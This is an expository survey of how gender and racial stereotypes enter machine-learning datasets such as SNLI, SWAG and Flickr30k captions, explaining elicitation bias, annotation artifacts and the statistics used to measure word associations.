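# Gender and racial bias from data elicitation and from film text and video in machine-learning datasets

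## How language and video datasets are made, and where demographic bias can enter

Researchers train and test language and vision systems on large collections of examples, and the way they gather those examples affects how men, women and racial groups appear in them. One common method is elicitation, in which researchers pay people to write or label something under set instructions. Another is to reuse existing material. Film is a popular source because, as Bertsch, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data*, scripts imitate natural conversation and cost far less than transcribing real talk. Both methods can bring gender and racial bias into a dataset. Paid writers may rely on stereotypes when they know little about the people they describe, and films follow patterns in whom they show and what those people do.

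In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) presented a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) that draws on both film text and paid labor. They wrote that keeping stylistic giveaways out of the benchmark helps with some of the bias from elicitation, but not with the bias in movies. How far that holds depends a good deal on who wrote each sentence in such a dataset and what they had in front of them at the time.

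### Two items and their origins

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) consists of labeled sentence pairs. One pair, labeled "contradiction", is "Two men in reflective apparel pull a hose over the side of a structure." and "Two men are pulling a hose off a boat indoors". The first sentence is a caption that someone wrote while looking at a photograph on Flickr. The photograph's number is listed in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. A second person, who saw the caption but not the photograph, wrote the second sentence and invented the detail of the boat.

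SWAG items come from films and YouTube videos. In one item, a man "rubs the inside corner of one eye wearily", and the next sentence breaks off after its subject, "A slim women in her late 20s, wearing a blue top" (the misspelling is in the data). A model has to pick the right ending, "stretches up to place her coat on the overhead rack", over wrong ones such as "comes to a toilet". The opening and the right ending are captions for a scene on a train in *Unbreakable*, whose title appears in the item's row on Hugging Face, while a language model wrote the wrong endings. The woman's build, age and top came from the film, so no worker had to imagine them. The captions around this one also describe the man's close-shaved head and dark gray suit, so this item is little evidence on its own of how films treat women, and measuring that requires counts over many items.

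### The inference task and the SNLI instructions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "neutral" if it might be true, and "contradiction" if it is definitely false.

Before 2015, the main hand-labeled datasets for natural language inference each held fewer than a thousand examples. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to help create enough sentence pairs to train neural networks. Nearly all the premises, the first sentences in each pair, came from Flickr30k, a set of roughly 160,000 captions that earlier crowd workers had written for 30,000 photographs.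 The new workers were shown a caption and told they would not see the photo. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, using "only the caption and what you know about the world".

In the instructions' example, a worker given a caption about two dogs running through a field could write "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. This procedure produced 570,152 pairs, with nearly equal numbers of each label because workers wrote one sentence of each kind for every caption.

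Bowman and colleagues had good reasons for the design. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, and earlier datasets had left that open. Having both sentences describe one photo mostly solves this problem. Hiding the photo ensured that a reader could work out the label from the text alone, but it also left the workers with very little information. To write the sentence that might be true, they had to add something that the caption did not contain, and the obvious source was general knowledge about what people like those described usually do.

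The quality checks could miss stereotypes because they tested only how two sentences were related. Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 pairs to four more workers each, who labeled the relation without knowing the writer's label. At least three of the five labels, including the writer's, agreed for 98% of pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. An insulting guess about the person in the caption could still pass as a valid neutral hypothesis.

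Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, distinguish two ways social bias could enter SNLI. Caption bias is already in the Flickr30k captions used as premises, either because of how people described the photos or because of which photos the collection contains. Elicitation bias enters when the SNLI writers produce hypotheses from those captions. They concede that the two may not be cleanly separable in practice, but the SNLI writers never saw the photos, so anything in a photo could reach a hypothesis only through its caption. Researchers can therefore learn something about what the writers added by comparing the words in the premises with those in the hypotheses.

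### A caption turned into a test question

A SWAG question gives a model one full sentence and the opening noun phrase of a second, and the model chooses which of four endings describes what is most likely to happen next. To make the questions, Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive video captions (in films, no more than 25 seconds apart), cut the second caption after its subject, and kept the rest as the correct ending. A language model then wrote 1,023 alternative endings for each opening. A filter replaced alternatives that simple classifiers could spot by their style, and Mechanical Turk workers rated some of the remaining endings as likely, unlikely or gibberish.

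Of the 113,557 questions, 62,118 come from film captions and the rest from ActivityNet Captions, which describes YouTube clips. In 25,618 questions, even the correct answer is machine-written, because a worker preferred it to the real caption.

Unlike SNLI's workers, SWAG's workers ranked endings and did not write any, so they had much less room to invent a motive or an occupation for somebody. The words come from people who describe videos, from scriptwriters, and from a language model trained first on books and then on those same captions. Associations in the captions can therefore appear in wrong endings as well as right ones.

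### What film data keeps and what it loses

"Film data" covers several kinds of material, and they differ in what a researcher can learn from them about gender or race.

| Kind of data | What it keeps | What it loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Dialogue with named speakers, and narration | Changes made during shooting | The script collection of Gorinski and Lapata |
| Subtitles | Spoken words | Action, and usually the speaker | OpenSubtitles |
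| Audio descriptions | Visible action, appearance and setting | Dialogue | LSMDC |
| Clips | Faces, bodies and movement | The story around the moment | Hollywood2 |

Audio descriptions are spoken accounts of what is on screen, for blind and partially sighted viewers. Trained describers write them, and professional narrators read them in the pauses between lines of dialogue. A two-hour film can take up to 60 hours of work. For *Movie Description* (2016), Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues paid for transcripts of these soundtracks, matched the sentences to the films and added sentences from 50 scripts. The resulting dataset, the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC), has 118,114 sentences from 202 films. Zellers and colleagues count 128,000 captions, which agrees with the size that *A Review of Deep Learning for Video Captioning* (2023) gives for the 2016 release.

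For some films, Rohrbach and colleagues had both a script and a description. In *The Ugly Truth*, the description says that Abby "clasps her hands around his face and kisses him passionately". The script adds that "for the first time in her life, she stops thinking", a remark about her character that no viewer could see. In *This Is 40*, the description characterizes the woman more than the script does. The script has "Debbie" opening a window to sneak a cigarette, while in the description "the wife and mother" sits there. A describer who leaves out a name has to refer to the character in some other way, and this one used a family role.

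These two sentences come from a very large corpus and don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that looking for bias in scripts could give different results from looking in descriptions of the same films. Scripts are also written before filming. When Rohrbach and colleagues matched text to video, they discarded about 19% of the words in the scripts, mostly because nothing in the film corresponded to them, compared with under 4% of the words in the descriptions.

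Subtitles are available in much larger quantities. Bertsch and colleagues put OpenSubtitles at about 400,000 films, the great majority of them apparently American. The files do not record speakers' gender and often omit their names, so researchers cannot use them directly to count women's lines. They do show how characters talk about men and women, including people who are not in the scene. This evidence is limited, though, because the audience can see who is who, so characters seldom need to mention anyone's gender or disability aloud.

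Hollywood2, which Rohrbach and colleagues describe among earlier resources, has 3,669 video clips from 69 films. The clips show who is on screen and for how long, but someone has to judge each person's gender or race from their appearance before anyone can count people by group. The makers of such datasets used scripts to locate the actions they wanted, so the film's text also has some influence on which clips are included.

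Each further processing step can remove more information. SWAG has "someone" in place of the character names in LSMDC, which is why its film items read oddly, but it keeps gendered pronouns, as in "her coat".

### Skew, association and artifact

Researchers use the word "bias" for several properties of a dataset that need not occur together.

Representation skew is a difference in how often groups appear. A set of captions with two male characters for every female character is skewed, even if the men and women do the same things.

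A stereotyped association is a difference in what groups are linked with when they appear. Rudinger and colleagues found that "gossip" is among the five hypothesis words most strongly tied to the word "women" in SNLI premises. A corpus could have this problem even with as many women as men. The researchers treat SNLI's demographic make-up as a separate matter, which they did not measure.

An annotation artifact is a pattern in wording or style that gives away the right answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in pairs labeled as contradictions. A model that has learned this pattern, which is unrelated to any social group, can label such pairs correctly without using the premise.

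However, the same few words can be both an artifact and a stereotype. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an SNLI premise about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that is definitely true mentions "at least three people" without identifying the woman. In the neutral hypothesis, she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". Clauses of purpose are typical of neutral hypotheses, so this one helps reveal the label. It is also a guess about the woman's motives that the caption does not support. Deleting the clause would remove both the artifact and the family association, while substituting another purpose, such as paying for a motorcycle, would remove only the association. Poliak and colleagues list "mom" among the words that indicate a neutral hypothesis,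 with 82% of its 17 uses under that label, which suggests that the overlap is not confined to one sentence.

### Answering with half of the question missing

Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that arise because the framing of a task affects what workers write. To test for them, they trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gets 34.3% on SNLI, but it got 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

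To find the words responsible, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a ratio of 3. A word that is equally common under every label has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts so that very rare words would not dominate the list. Rudinger and colleagues use the same measure on SNLI but replace the label with a word in the premise.

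Workers seem to have used shortcuts to finish the task quickly. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog or "person" for a man or woman. For neutral sentences, which tended to be longer, they added adjectives and reasons. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", said the person was asleep, or replaced a dog with a cat. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example about the two dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Stereotypes plausibly enter the data in a similar way, since they are also a quick way to produce a believable sentence about a stranger.

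Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, with a neural network in place of fastText. They sorted the datasets by how the hypotheses came about:

- In elicited datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. The model scored 69.0% on SNLI against a baseline of 34.3%, and about 55% on MultiNLI against 35%.
- In judged datasets, people only labeled pairs that came from elsewhere. On three of the five the model did no better than the baseline, and on the other two it gained 5 to 7 percentage points.
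- In recast datasets, a program converted data from another task. The gains were zero, 4 and 21 points.

The largest gains thus tended to come on datasets written on request, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only two such datasets and MultiNLI largely copied SNLI's procedure. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by construction method. The 21-point gain came on a dataset for which nobody wrote hypotheses. There the model could predict from the words alone that "experts" are sentient and a "campaign" is not, which is knowledge about the world and hardly a defect of the data.

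Later work strengthens the case against the procedure. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) studies clinical text for which annotators also wrote one hypothesis of each kind. It reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 62.6 for a hypothesis-only classifier and 33.3 for the baseline. Replacing the workers with a language model does not help much. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 wrote.

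None of these scores measures gender or racial bias. "Nobody" and "mom" can both raise a classifier's accuracy, and the accuracy does not show which word it used. The scores can also miss a stereotype completely. If workers had put gossip into all three of their sentences whenever a caption mentioned women, the word would not help a hypothesis-only classifier guess the label, but the dataset would associate women with gossip just as strongly.

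### Training material and target

Researchers use these datasets both to train models and to rank them. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* describes both uses for SNLI, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Situations With Adversarial Generations* does the same for SWAG. The card's section on biases contains only a placeholder.

Training on a skewed dataset can affect systems that have no obvious connection with it. Rudinger and colleagues worry about overgeneralization, in which a model extends a pattern in its data further than the evidence warrants. Zellers and colleagues mention that other researchers have built models trained on NLI data into systems that caption video and summarize text. Someone using such a summarizer would have no reason to think about the photo captions that Mechanical Turk workers wrote.

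Bias is easier to overlook when film or video supplies the target answers. On most SWAG questions, the right answer is whatever happened next in the film or video. If women in films smile after an argument more often than men do, a model that predicts this will score slightly higher than one that does not. A developer who compares the two will keep the first, even if nobody involved holds any view about women.

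There is good evidence that models pick up regularities of this sort. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because the hard pairs are inherently more difficult, and the experiment tested for artifacts and did not measure stereotypes. But training reinforces any pattern that lowers a model's error, and that can include beliefs about women as well as the use of negation.

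Benchmarks also stay in use for a long time. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI's development set, nine years after its release. Even a developer who only tests on those 10,000 pairs relies partly on their labels to judge which model is better.

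## Stereotypes in sentences written on request: the SNLI study

SNLI's writers had to describe a photo they had never seen, using one caption and their general knowledge. Rudinger and colleagues suspected that people with so little information would rely on stereotypes, and they looked for evidence of this in the words the writers chose after reading about a woman, an old man or an Asian person. They measured the data directly rather than training a model, so that their results would not depend on one type of model.

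### Counting across the two sentences

To look for gender stereotypes in SNLI, Rudinger and colleagues counted how often a word in a premise, which is a Flickr30k caption, occurs together with a word in the hypothesis an SNLI worker wrote for it. If a caption mentions women and the hypothesis mentions gossip, that counts as one co-occurrence of "women" and "gossip". The second word comes from the SNLI worker, whereas counting all the words near "women" would mix the workers' words with those of the Flickr30k describers.

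The workers saw only the captions, so any bias in the Flickr30k photos and captions, which other researchers have studied separately, should show up mainly on the premise side of the count.

The separation is incomplete, however, because each count uses a single premise word, while the worker read the whole caption. If captions about women mention hair salons more often than captions about men, workers will write about hairdressers more often after reading about women, even if they hold no stereotype. The example commands that Rudinger and May published with their code drop any hypothesis word that occurs in the premise, a step the paper does not mention. This keeps copied words out of the results, but "hairdresser" could still follow from "salon". A stricter test would give workers two captions that differ only in the person's gender, which SNLI's procedure did not include.

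### Measuring the strength of an association

Rudinger and colleagues ranked the words by the PMI between premise words and hypothesis words. They counted word pairs, each with one word from a premise and one from its hypothesis. In an invented example with 1,000 word pairs, "women" is the premise word in 100, "gossip" is the hypothesis word in 20, and 10 pairs have both. If the two words were unrelated, the expected number of pairs with both would be 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2. The observed number is 5 times as high, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61.

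PMI tends to favor rare words. In this example, "women" is in a tenth of the pairs, so a word that occurs only with "women" has a ratio of 10 and would rank above "gossip", whether it occurs five times or five hundred. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), warned that the measure becomes unstable when counts are very small. They ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, a threshold they called "simple but arbitrary". Rudinger and colleagues used nearly the same threshold, leaving out co-occurrences with a count below five.

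They then listed the five or ten highest-ranking hypothesis words for each of many terms for people. The terms came from the types of discrimination recognized by the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination. These types include age, disability, national origin, pregnancy, race, religion and sex. Some terms combined two categories, as in "Asian woman". To save space, the paper prints only a selection of lists that show harmful stereotypes, so readers can't judge from the printed tables how typical such lists are. The code and the full set of terms are online.

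### Separating associations from chance

Because a high PMI can come from too little data to trust, Rudinger and colleagues also used a likelihood-ratio test. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) had recommended this test for text because common alternatives greatly exaggerate the significance of rare events. The test measures how much better the data fit the assumption that two words are related than the assumption that they are not. The counts for the invented example are below, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets.

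| | "gossip" in the hypothesis | Another hypothesis word |
|---|---|---|
| "women" in the premise | 10 (2) | 90 (98) |
| Another premise word | 10 (18) | 890 (882) |

With $O$ for an observed count and $E$ for the expected one, the test statistic adds up the four cells:

$$G^2 = 2 \sum O \ln \frac{O}{E} \approx 21.2$$

If the words were unrelated, the statistic would exceed 10.8 about one time in a thousand, so 21.2 is strong evidence of a link. If there were only 100 word pairs in the same proportions, with a single pair containing both words, the PMI would still be 1.61, but the statistic would fall to about 2.1, which chance alone would reach about one time in seven. The formula for the test in the 2017 paper has sums where it should have products. Rudinger and May note this error alongside the code and say that the results used the correct version.

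Testing a very large number of word pairs also makes some chance matches likely. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (2004) gives an example from 500,000 English-French sentence pairs. If an English word and a French word each occur only once, the probability that they land in the same sentence pair by chance is one in 500,000. But there are about 391 million possible pairs of such words, so about 780 of them should share a sentence pair by chance.

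Rudinger and colleagues handled this with the Holm-Bonferroni procedure. It sorts the test results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. The smallest p-value must be below the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next below the threshold divided by one test fewer, and so on until one fails. That result and all those after it count as not significant. With a million candidate word pairs and a threshold of 0.001, the smallest p-value would have to be below one in a billion. The invented "gossip" result has a p-value of about four in a million, so it would fail.

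The test is therefore demanding, and a word that fails it may still reflect a real association that has too few examples to pass. Results for the words that pass are also somewhat uncertain. Moore notes that the test may be unreliable when chance predicts fewer than five co-occurrences, which was true of 93% of the word pairs in Moore's corpus that occurred together more often than expected.

### Gender and age

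The clearest stereotypes concern gender. With all three kinds of sentence combined, the five words most strongly associated with "women" are "actresses", "husbands", "womens", "gossip" and "wemon", and all five pass the test. For "woman", "hairdresser" passes, but "grieving", "receptionist" and "widow" do not. For "mother", "kissed" passes.

The combined results for men are much weaker. None of the top five words for "man", which include "rock-climbing" and "armband", passes the test. The list for "men" includes "supervisors" and "contractors", but only "mens" passes. Looking at each kind of sentence separately gives better evidence about men.

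Rudinger and colleagues group the words for women under several stereotypes: emotional warmth ("smile", "kissed"), service jobs mostly held by women ("hairdresser"), physical appearance ("bikinis"), talkativeness ("gossip") and being defined by their relationship to men ("husbands", "men"). For men they identify physical labor ("cowboys", "workers") and technical work ("computers", "engineers"). In *Bias in Text*, the slides for a seminar talk, Rudinger (2017) adds crime and violence, with "thieves", "guns" and "fighting" as examples. "Guns" and "fighting" come from the lists for "boys", and "guns" does not pass the test.

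The word "men" is weak evidence that the workers defined women through men, and "husbands" is better evidence. "Men" is associated with "women" only in sentences that workers had to make false, and the easiest way to do that is to replace the women in the caption with men.

The results for children are similar. "Pigtails" is associated with "girl", and "jumprope" and "ballerinas" with "girls". But "giggle" passes the test for "boys", although giggling is not a typical masculine stereotype. Among the age terms, "knits" and "scarf" are associated with "old woman", and "ferret" and "wrapping" with "old man". "Salon" passes the test for "young woman", while "attractive" is in the same list but does not pass.

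### Race, ethnicity and nationality

Individual terms for race and nationality have less strongly stereotyped associations. Rudinger and colleagues point to associations with food and eating in the results for Asian people. "Shrimp", "rice" and "cooks" pass the test for "Asian man", although "food" and "eating" do not pass it for "Asians". The outdated and often offensive word "oriental" passes the test for both "Asian" and "Asian woman". The words that pass for "African" include "pots" and "village". Other results, such as "pancakes" for "white man", have no obvious connection with a stereotype.

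Many of the remaining words are names of other groups. The list for "Black man" includes "white", and the list for "white man" includes "Black". Rudinger and colleagues attribute this largely to some workers writing false sentences by replacing the race or nationality given in a caption with a different one. Their paper does not report the racial results by label, but later work supports the explanation. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), which repeated the study with language models as writers, also reanalyzed about a third of SNLI. In the false sentences from that third, the top words for "Asian" were "American", "white" and "Black".

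Swapping one race for another teaches a model that a mismatch in race words signals a contradiction, though it attributes no stereotyped behavior to anyone. The swapped words also take up places in a list of only five words, so other associations may be left out.

Rudinger and colleagues warn that the weaker results for race do not mean that racial stereotypes are absent. Gender is easier to see in a photo than race, and the dataset may contain too few examples of the racial terms. Even ordinary words can be rare in text. Dunning lists "headache" and "winter" among the words that occurred fewer than five times in half a million words of news reports.

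This can hide a stereotype. Suppose that a racial term occurs in the premises of 600 sentence pairs, and that a stereotyped word occurs in one of every 2,000 hypotheses. Chance predicts 0.3 co-occurrences. If workers used the word five times as often for this group, there would still be only about 1.5, well short of the minimum of five. For a term a hundred times as common, the same fivefold difference would produce about 150 co-occurrences and would be easy to detect. Rudinger and colleagues suggest combining the counts for related words in future work, which would help with this problem.

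### Openly hostile sentences

Some of the harmful content is obvious without statistics. Rudinger and colleagues print six pairs in which the premise is harmless and the hypothesis contains a harmful stereotype, a slur or other insulting language. Given a caption about an African American man looking at meat that hangs outside a building, a worker asked for a false sentence wrote that a Black man is in jail. Given a caption about Muslim worshipers marching towards Mecca, a worker asked for a sentence that might be true called them terrorists. A third worker described an adult with red boots and a purse as a prostitute looking for clients. The other three hypotheses use demeaning words about disabled children, a woman's clothes and a man dressed as a woman.

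These sentences are more direct evidence of elicitation bias than the word lists, because the reader can check that nothing in the caption suggested the insult. The paper does not estimate how common such sentences are in the corpus of 570,000 pairs.

It is also unclear why people wrote these sentences. Rudinger and colleagues mention workers' backgrounds, political views and anonymity, and say that workers may not have realized the harm their sentences might do. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some workers, when asked for a false sentence, tried to write an outrageous one. This could explain the sentence about jail, but not the insults in sentences that were supposed to be true.

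### Why "might be true" invites stereotypes

Rudinger and colleagues also ran the gender analysis separately for each label. The table lists the top ten words for "women" and "men" in rank order, with a dagger marking those that pass the significance test.

| Word in the caption | Definitely true | Might be true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | scarves†, ladies†, womens†, wemon†, females†, woman†, affection, dressing, chat, smile† | actresses†, gossip†, husbands†, womens†, nuns†, bridesmaids†, gossiping†, ladies†, strippers, purses | womens†, wemon, bikinis†, ladies†, towels, females†, politics, dresses†, discussing, men† |
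| men | mens†, guys†, guitars, cowboys†, remove, dock, dudes, workers†, computers†, boxers | lumberjacks, mens†, supervisors, thieves†, homosexual, roofers, reminisce†, contractors, groomsmen, engineers† | dudes, mens†, motel†, gossip, surfboards, wives, caps, sailors, floors, helmets |

Stereotypes appear under every label, but Rudinger and colleagues find them especially strong in the sentences that might be true. They suggest that the instruction causes this. A worker can write a true sentence by leaving something out. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's true sentences use only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other sentences. A false sentence is also easy to write, since almost anything incompatible with the caption will do. Only the sentence that might be true requires an invented detail that fits the caption. If the caption says only that some women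 are talking, the worker has to decide what they are talking about, and the stereotype that women gossip comes easily to mind.

The design of SNLI makes this comparison fairer than most. People wrote all three kinds of sentence for each caption, so the three columns are based on practically the same captions. Differences between the columns must come mainly from the instructions and how people responded to them.

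The difference is also less consistent across groups than the general statement implies. Excluding synonyms and misspellings, two words for women pass the test in the true sentences, six in the possibly true ones and three in the false ones. For men the numbers are three, three and one. The comparison of true and possibly true sentences therefore supports the explanation for women but not for men. The lists for girls also support it, since "slumber", "cheerleading", "bikinis" and "selfies" all pass in the possibly true sentences.

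Part of the contrast may come from using top-ten lists. Half of the words listed for women in the true sentences are other words or spellings for women, because restating the caption produces synonyms, and these leave less room on the list for anything else. Sentences that might be true are also longer, so more words can reach the minimum count of five. Gururangan and colleagues give their median length as nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the true sentences have seven or fewer. These differences make it harder to say how much stronger the stereotypes are in sentences that might be true, though they don't explain why the added words include "gossip" and "husbands".

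This pattern bears on the SWAG paper's claim that limiting artifacts helps with some elicited bias. A stereotype that occurs mostly under one label helps reveal that label, so a procedure that removes such clues could also remove some of the stereotype. "Bikinis" would be harder to catch because it is associated with women in false sentences and with girls in sentences that might be true, which makes it a weaker clue to the right label on its own.

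### How stable the word lists are

The significance test treats the observations as independent, but in SNLI they are not. Flickr30k has about five captions per photo, and SNLI has several hypotheses per caption, so one unusual photo could account for many co-occurrences. This may be how "ferret" came to be associated with old men. Individual workers, who wrote more than 200 hypotheses each on average, could have a similar effect. Bowman and colleagues caught a few of them reusing the same sentence for many captions. "Sking", a misspelling of "skiing", passes the strictest test for "girls", both overall and in the false sentences, which looks more like the result of one person repeating a sentence than of a widespread belief about girls.

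The results also depend on the sample and the method. When Proebsting and Poliak reanalyzed their smaller portion of SNLI with a minimum count of three, the top words for "women" in the sentences that might be true were "woman", "party", "a", "group" and "tall". "Gossip" and "husbands" had disappeared. For "men", the same analysis gave "businessmen", "workers" and "construction", which is close to the 2017 result. For most racial terms, it gave only uninformative words such as "is" and "the".

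Proebsting and Poliak also counted words that occur together within the same hypothesis. In SNLI, "woman" is associated with "makeup" and "knitting", and "men" with "wrestling" and "suits". This method doesn't account for which words were already in the caption, so it is less suited to isolating what the workers added. But the results suggest that the broad contrast between appearance and domestic activities for women and work and physical activity for men is more reliable than any particular word.

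Each of the 2017 lists also covers only one group. Rudinger and colleagues describe talkativeness as a stereotype that workers applied to women and not to men. Yet "gossip" is also among the top ten words for "men" in the false sentences, though it does not pass the test there. Workers may have picked it because gossiping men seemed unlikely, but the lists don't show their reasons.

A direct comparison would be more informative. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract the PMI for one group from the PMI for the other, which leaves the logarithm of a simple ratio:

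$$\log \frac{p(\text{gossip} \mid \text{women})}{p(\text{gossip} \mid \text{men})}$$

In their Wikipedia data, for example, "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. The method also gives a margin of error. Suppose that in the invented SNLI example "men" is in 200 of the word pairs and 4 of those contain "gossip". The word is then 5 times as likely with women as with men (10% against 2%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 16. It would be fairly certain that "gossip" appears more often with women, but not how much more often. Rudinger and colleagues give no such intervals, so their rankings don't show how much more often workers stereotyped one group than another.

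### Does a neutral sentence do any harm?

Rudinger and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the concern about sentences that might be true. A neutral hypothesis may or may not be true, so including it in a pair does not assert it. A model that correctly learns the pair about the Muslim worshipers will learn that the caption does not show them to be terrorists. On this view, a neutral stereotype might even help teach a model not to draw unsupported conclusions.

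They reply that a model may not treat "neutral" as an absence of information. If it treats neutral sentences as equally likely to be true or false, it in effect assigns a 50% probability to whatever the workers wrote. This does little damage when the sentence guesses that some women are at a party, but 50% is far too high for an accusation of terrorism, and the error harms the groups about whom people write such things.

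Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, did not study stereotypes, but their data help to assess this reply. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, for about 61,600 SNLI pairs. The neutral sentences in their training data were rated 42.5% likely on average, so "as likely as not" is a reasonable description of the group but a poor one of individual sentences. For the caption "A man is singing into a microphone", one neutral sentence says that he performs a song, which workers rated at 95%. Another says that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, which they rated at 0.6%.

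Chen and colleagues also trained a model in roughly the way that Rudinger and colleagues feared. They first gave every neutral pair the same score of 0.425, and the model's predictions bunched around that value and the two values for the other labels. Further training on the individual ratings spread the predictions out. The worry is therefore realistic for a system that turns labels into probabilities. It applies less clearly to an ordinary classifier, which only has to assign the label "neutral", not estimate how likely the sentence is. Rudinger and colleagues did not train a model in their 2017 study, so it cannot show how often the harm occurs in practice.

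Replacing the labels with people's ratings might not solve the problem, because raters may share the writers' assumptions. Given a caption about an elderly woman making a design on a loom, raters put the chance that she is a seamstress at 92%. The loom is some evidence for this, but they did not rate an elderly man at the same loom, so we can't tell how much the woman's gender affected their estimate.

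The objection also applies only to neutral sentences. Two of the six hostile examples, one using a demeaning word for children who cannot walk and one insulting a woman's shorts, are labeled "definitely true". A model that fits those pairs learns to infer the insult from the plain description.

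## Gender and race in image captions and visual questions

Unlike SNLI's writers, the people who wrote the Flickr30k captions and SWAG's film captions could see what they were describing. Several studies have still found many stereotypes in such captions, which suggests that missing information is not the only cause.

This caption bias can come from the choice of photos and from what describers mention or guess about the people in them. A dataset that reuses the captions inherits all of this bias, and rewording its later sentences does not change who was in the photos.

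### Guesses about people in plain view

Workers who captioned Flickr8k, a smaller set that became part of Flickr30k, were given only the photos. The dataset's makers concluded that the captions contained only what the photos showed. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), van Miltenburg disputed this with a photo of a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, who stand indoors looking at each other. Only one of the five captions keeps to what is visible. Another reads "A manager talks to an employee about job performance", and two more call the man her boss. Collecting several captions per photo does not correct for an assumption that the describers share.

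Van Miltenburg sorted such unwarranted inferences into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. Describers called older people near children their parents and a man in a workshop a graphics designer. They called dark-skinned people African-American wherever the photo came from. One wrote that a man was fastening a climbing harness "in order to have some fun". Purpose clauses like this are also typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses. Van Miltenburg collected these examples by browsing and did not estimate how common they are.

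The habit extends beyond American workers. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen compared Dutch, German and English captions of the same 1,014 Flickr30k photos. Workers in all three languages guessed at relationships, often taking a woman with an infant to be the mother.

People who write image captions sometimes guess a person's gender. In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) examined Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of more than 120,000 photos, most with five captions each. In one blurred photo, somebody is doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three caption writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person", though nothing in the photo rules out a woman. For a distant snowboarder, two used a male word, two wrote "woman", and one wrote "snowboarder".

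Bhargava's counts show 615 photos of a single person with at least one caption using a male word and one using a female word. They miss photos like the motorcycle one, where everyone who guessed the person's gender guessed the same. The errors also lean toward male words. In 77 photos, four describers used a female word and one used a male word, while the reverse happened in 47, even though COCO has far more photos of men.

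Most gender words in the captions are nevertheless correct. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) reports that three people checked the gender given in the captions of 400 COCO photos and confirmed it for 92% of the women and 95% of the men. Most conflicts occurred when the person's gender was unclear or hidden. In those cases, the caption writers tended to rely on context or stereotypes.

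### Why describers name some races and not others

Linguists call a category unmarked if speakers treat it as the default and leave it unsaid, and marked if they name it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) summarizes research extending this idea to social groups: people treat whiteness and masculinity as norms and name other identities. For example, people say "female surgeon" but rarely "male surgeon".

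To test this for race, van Miltenburg searched Flickr30k for captions that named a baby's race or ethnicity, then looked through all 697 photos with "baby" in a caption. Describers had named the baby's race or ethnicity in 5 of 504 photos of white babies (1%), 3 of 66 photos of Asian babies (5%) and 4 of 36 photos of Black babies (11%). The Asian figure includes captions that described the mother as Asian. Only 12 photos had such captions, so the percentages show the direction of the difference but are not a reliable measure of its size.

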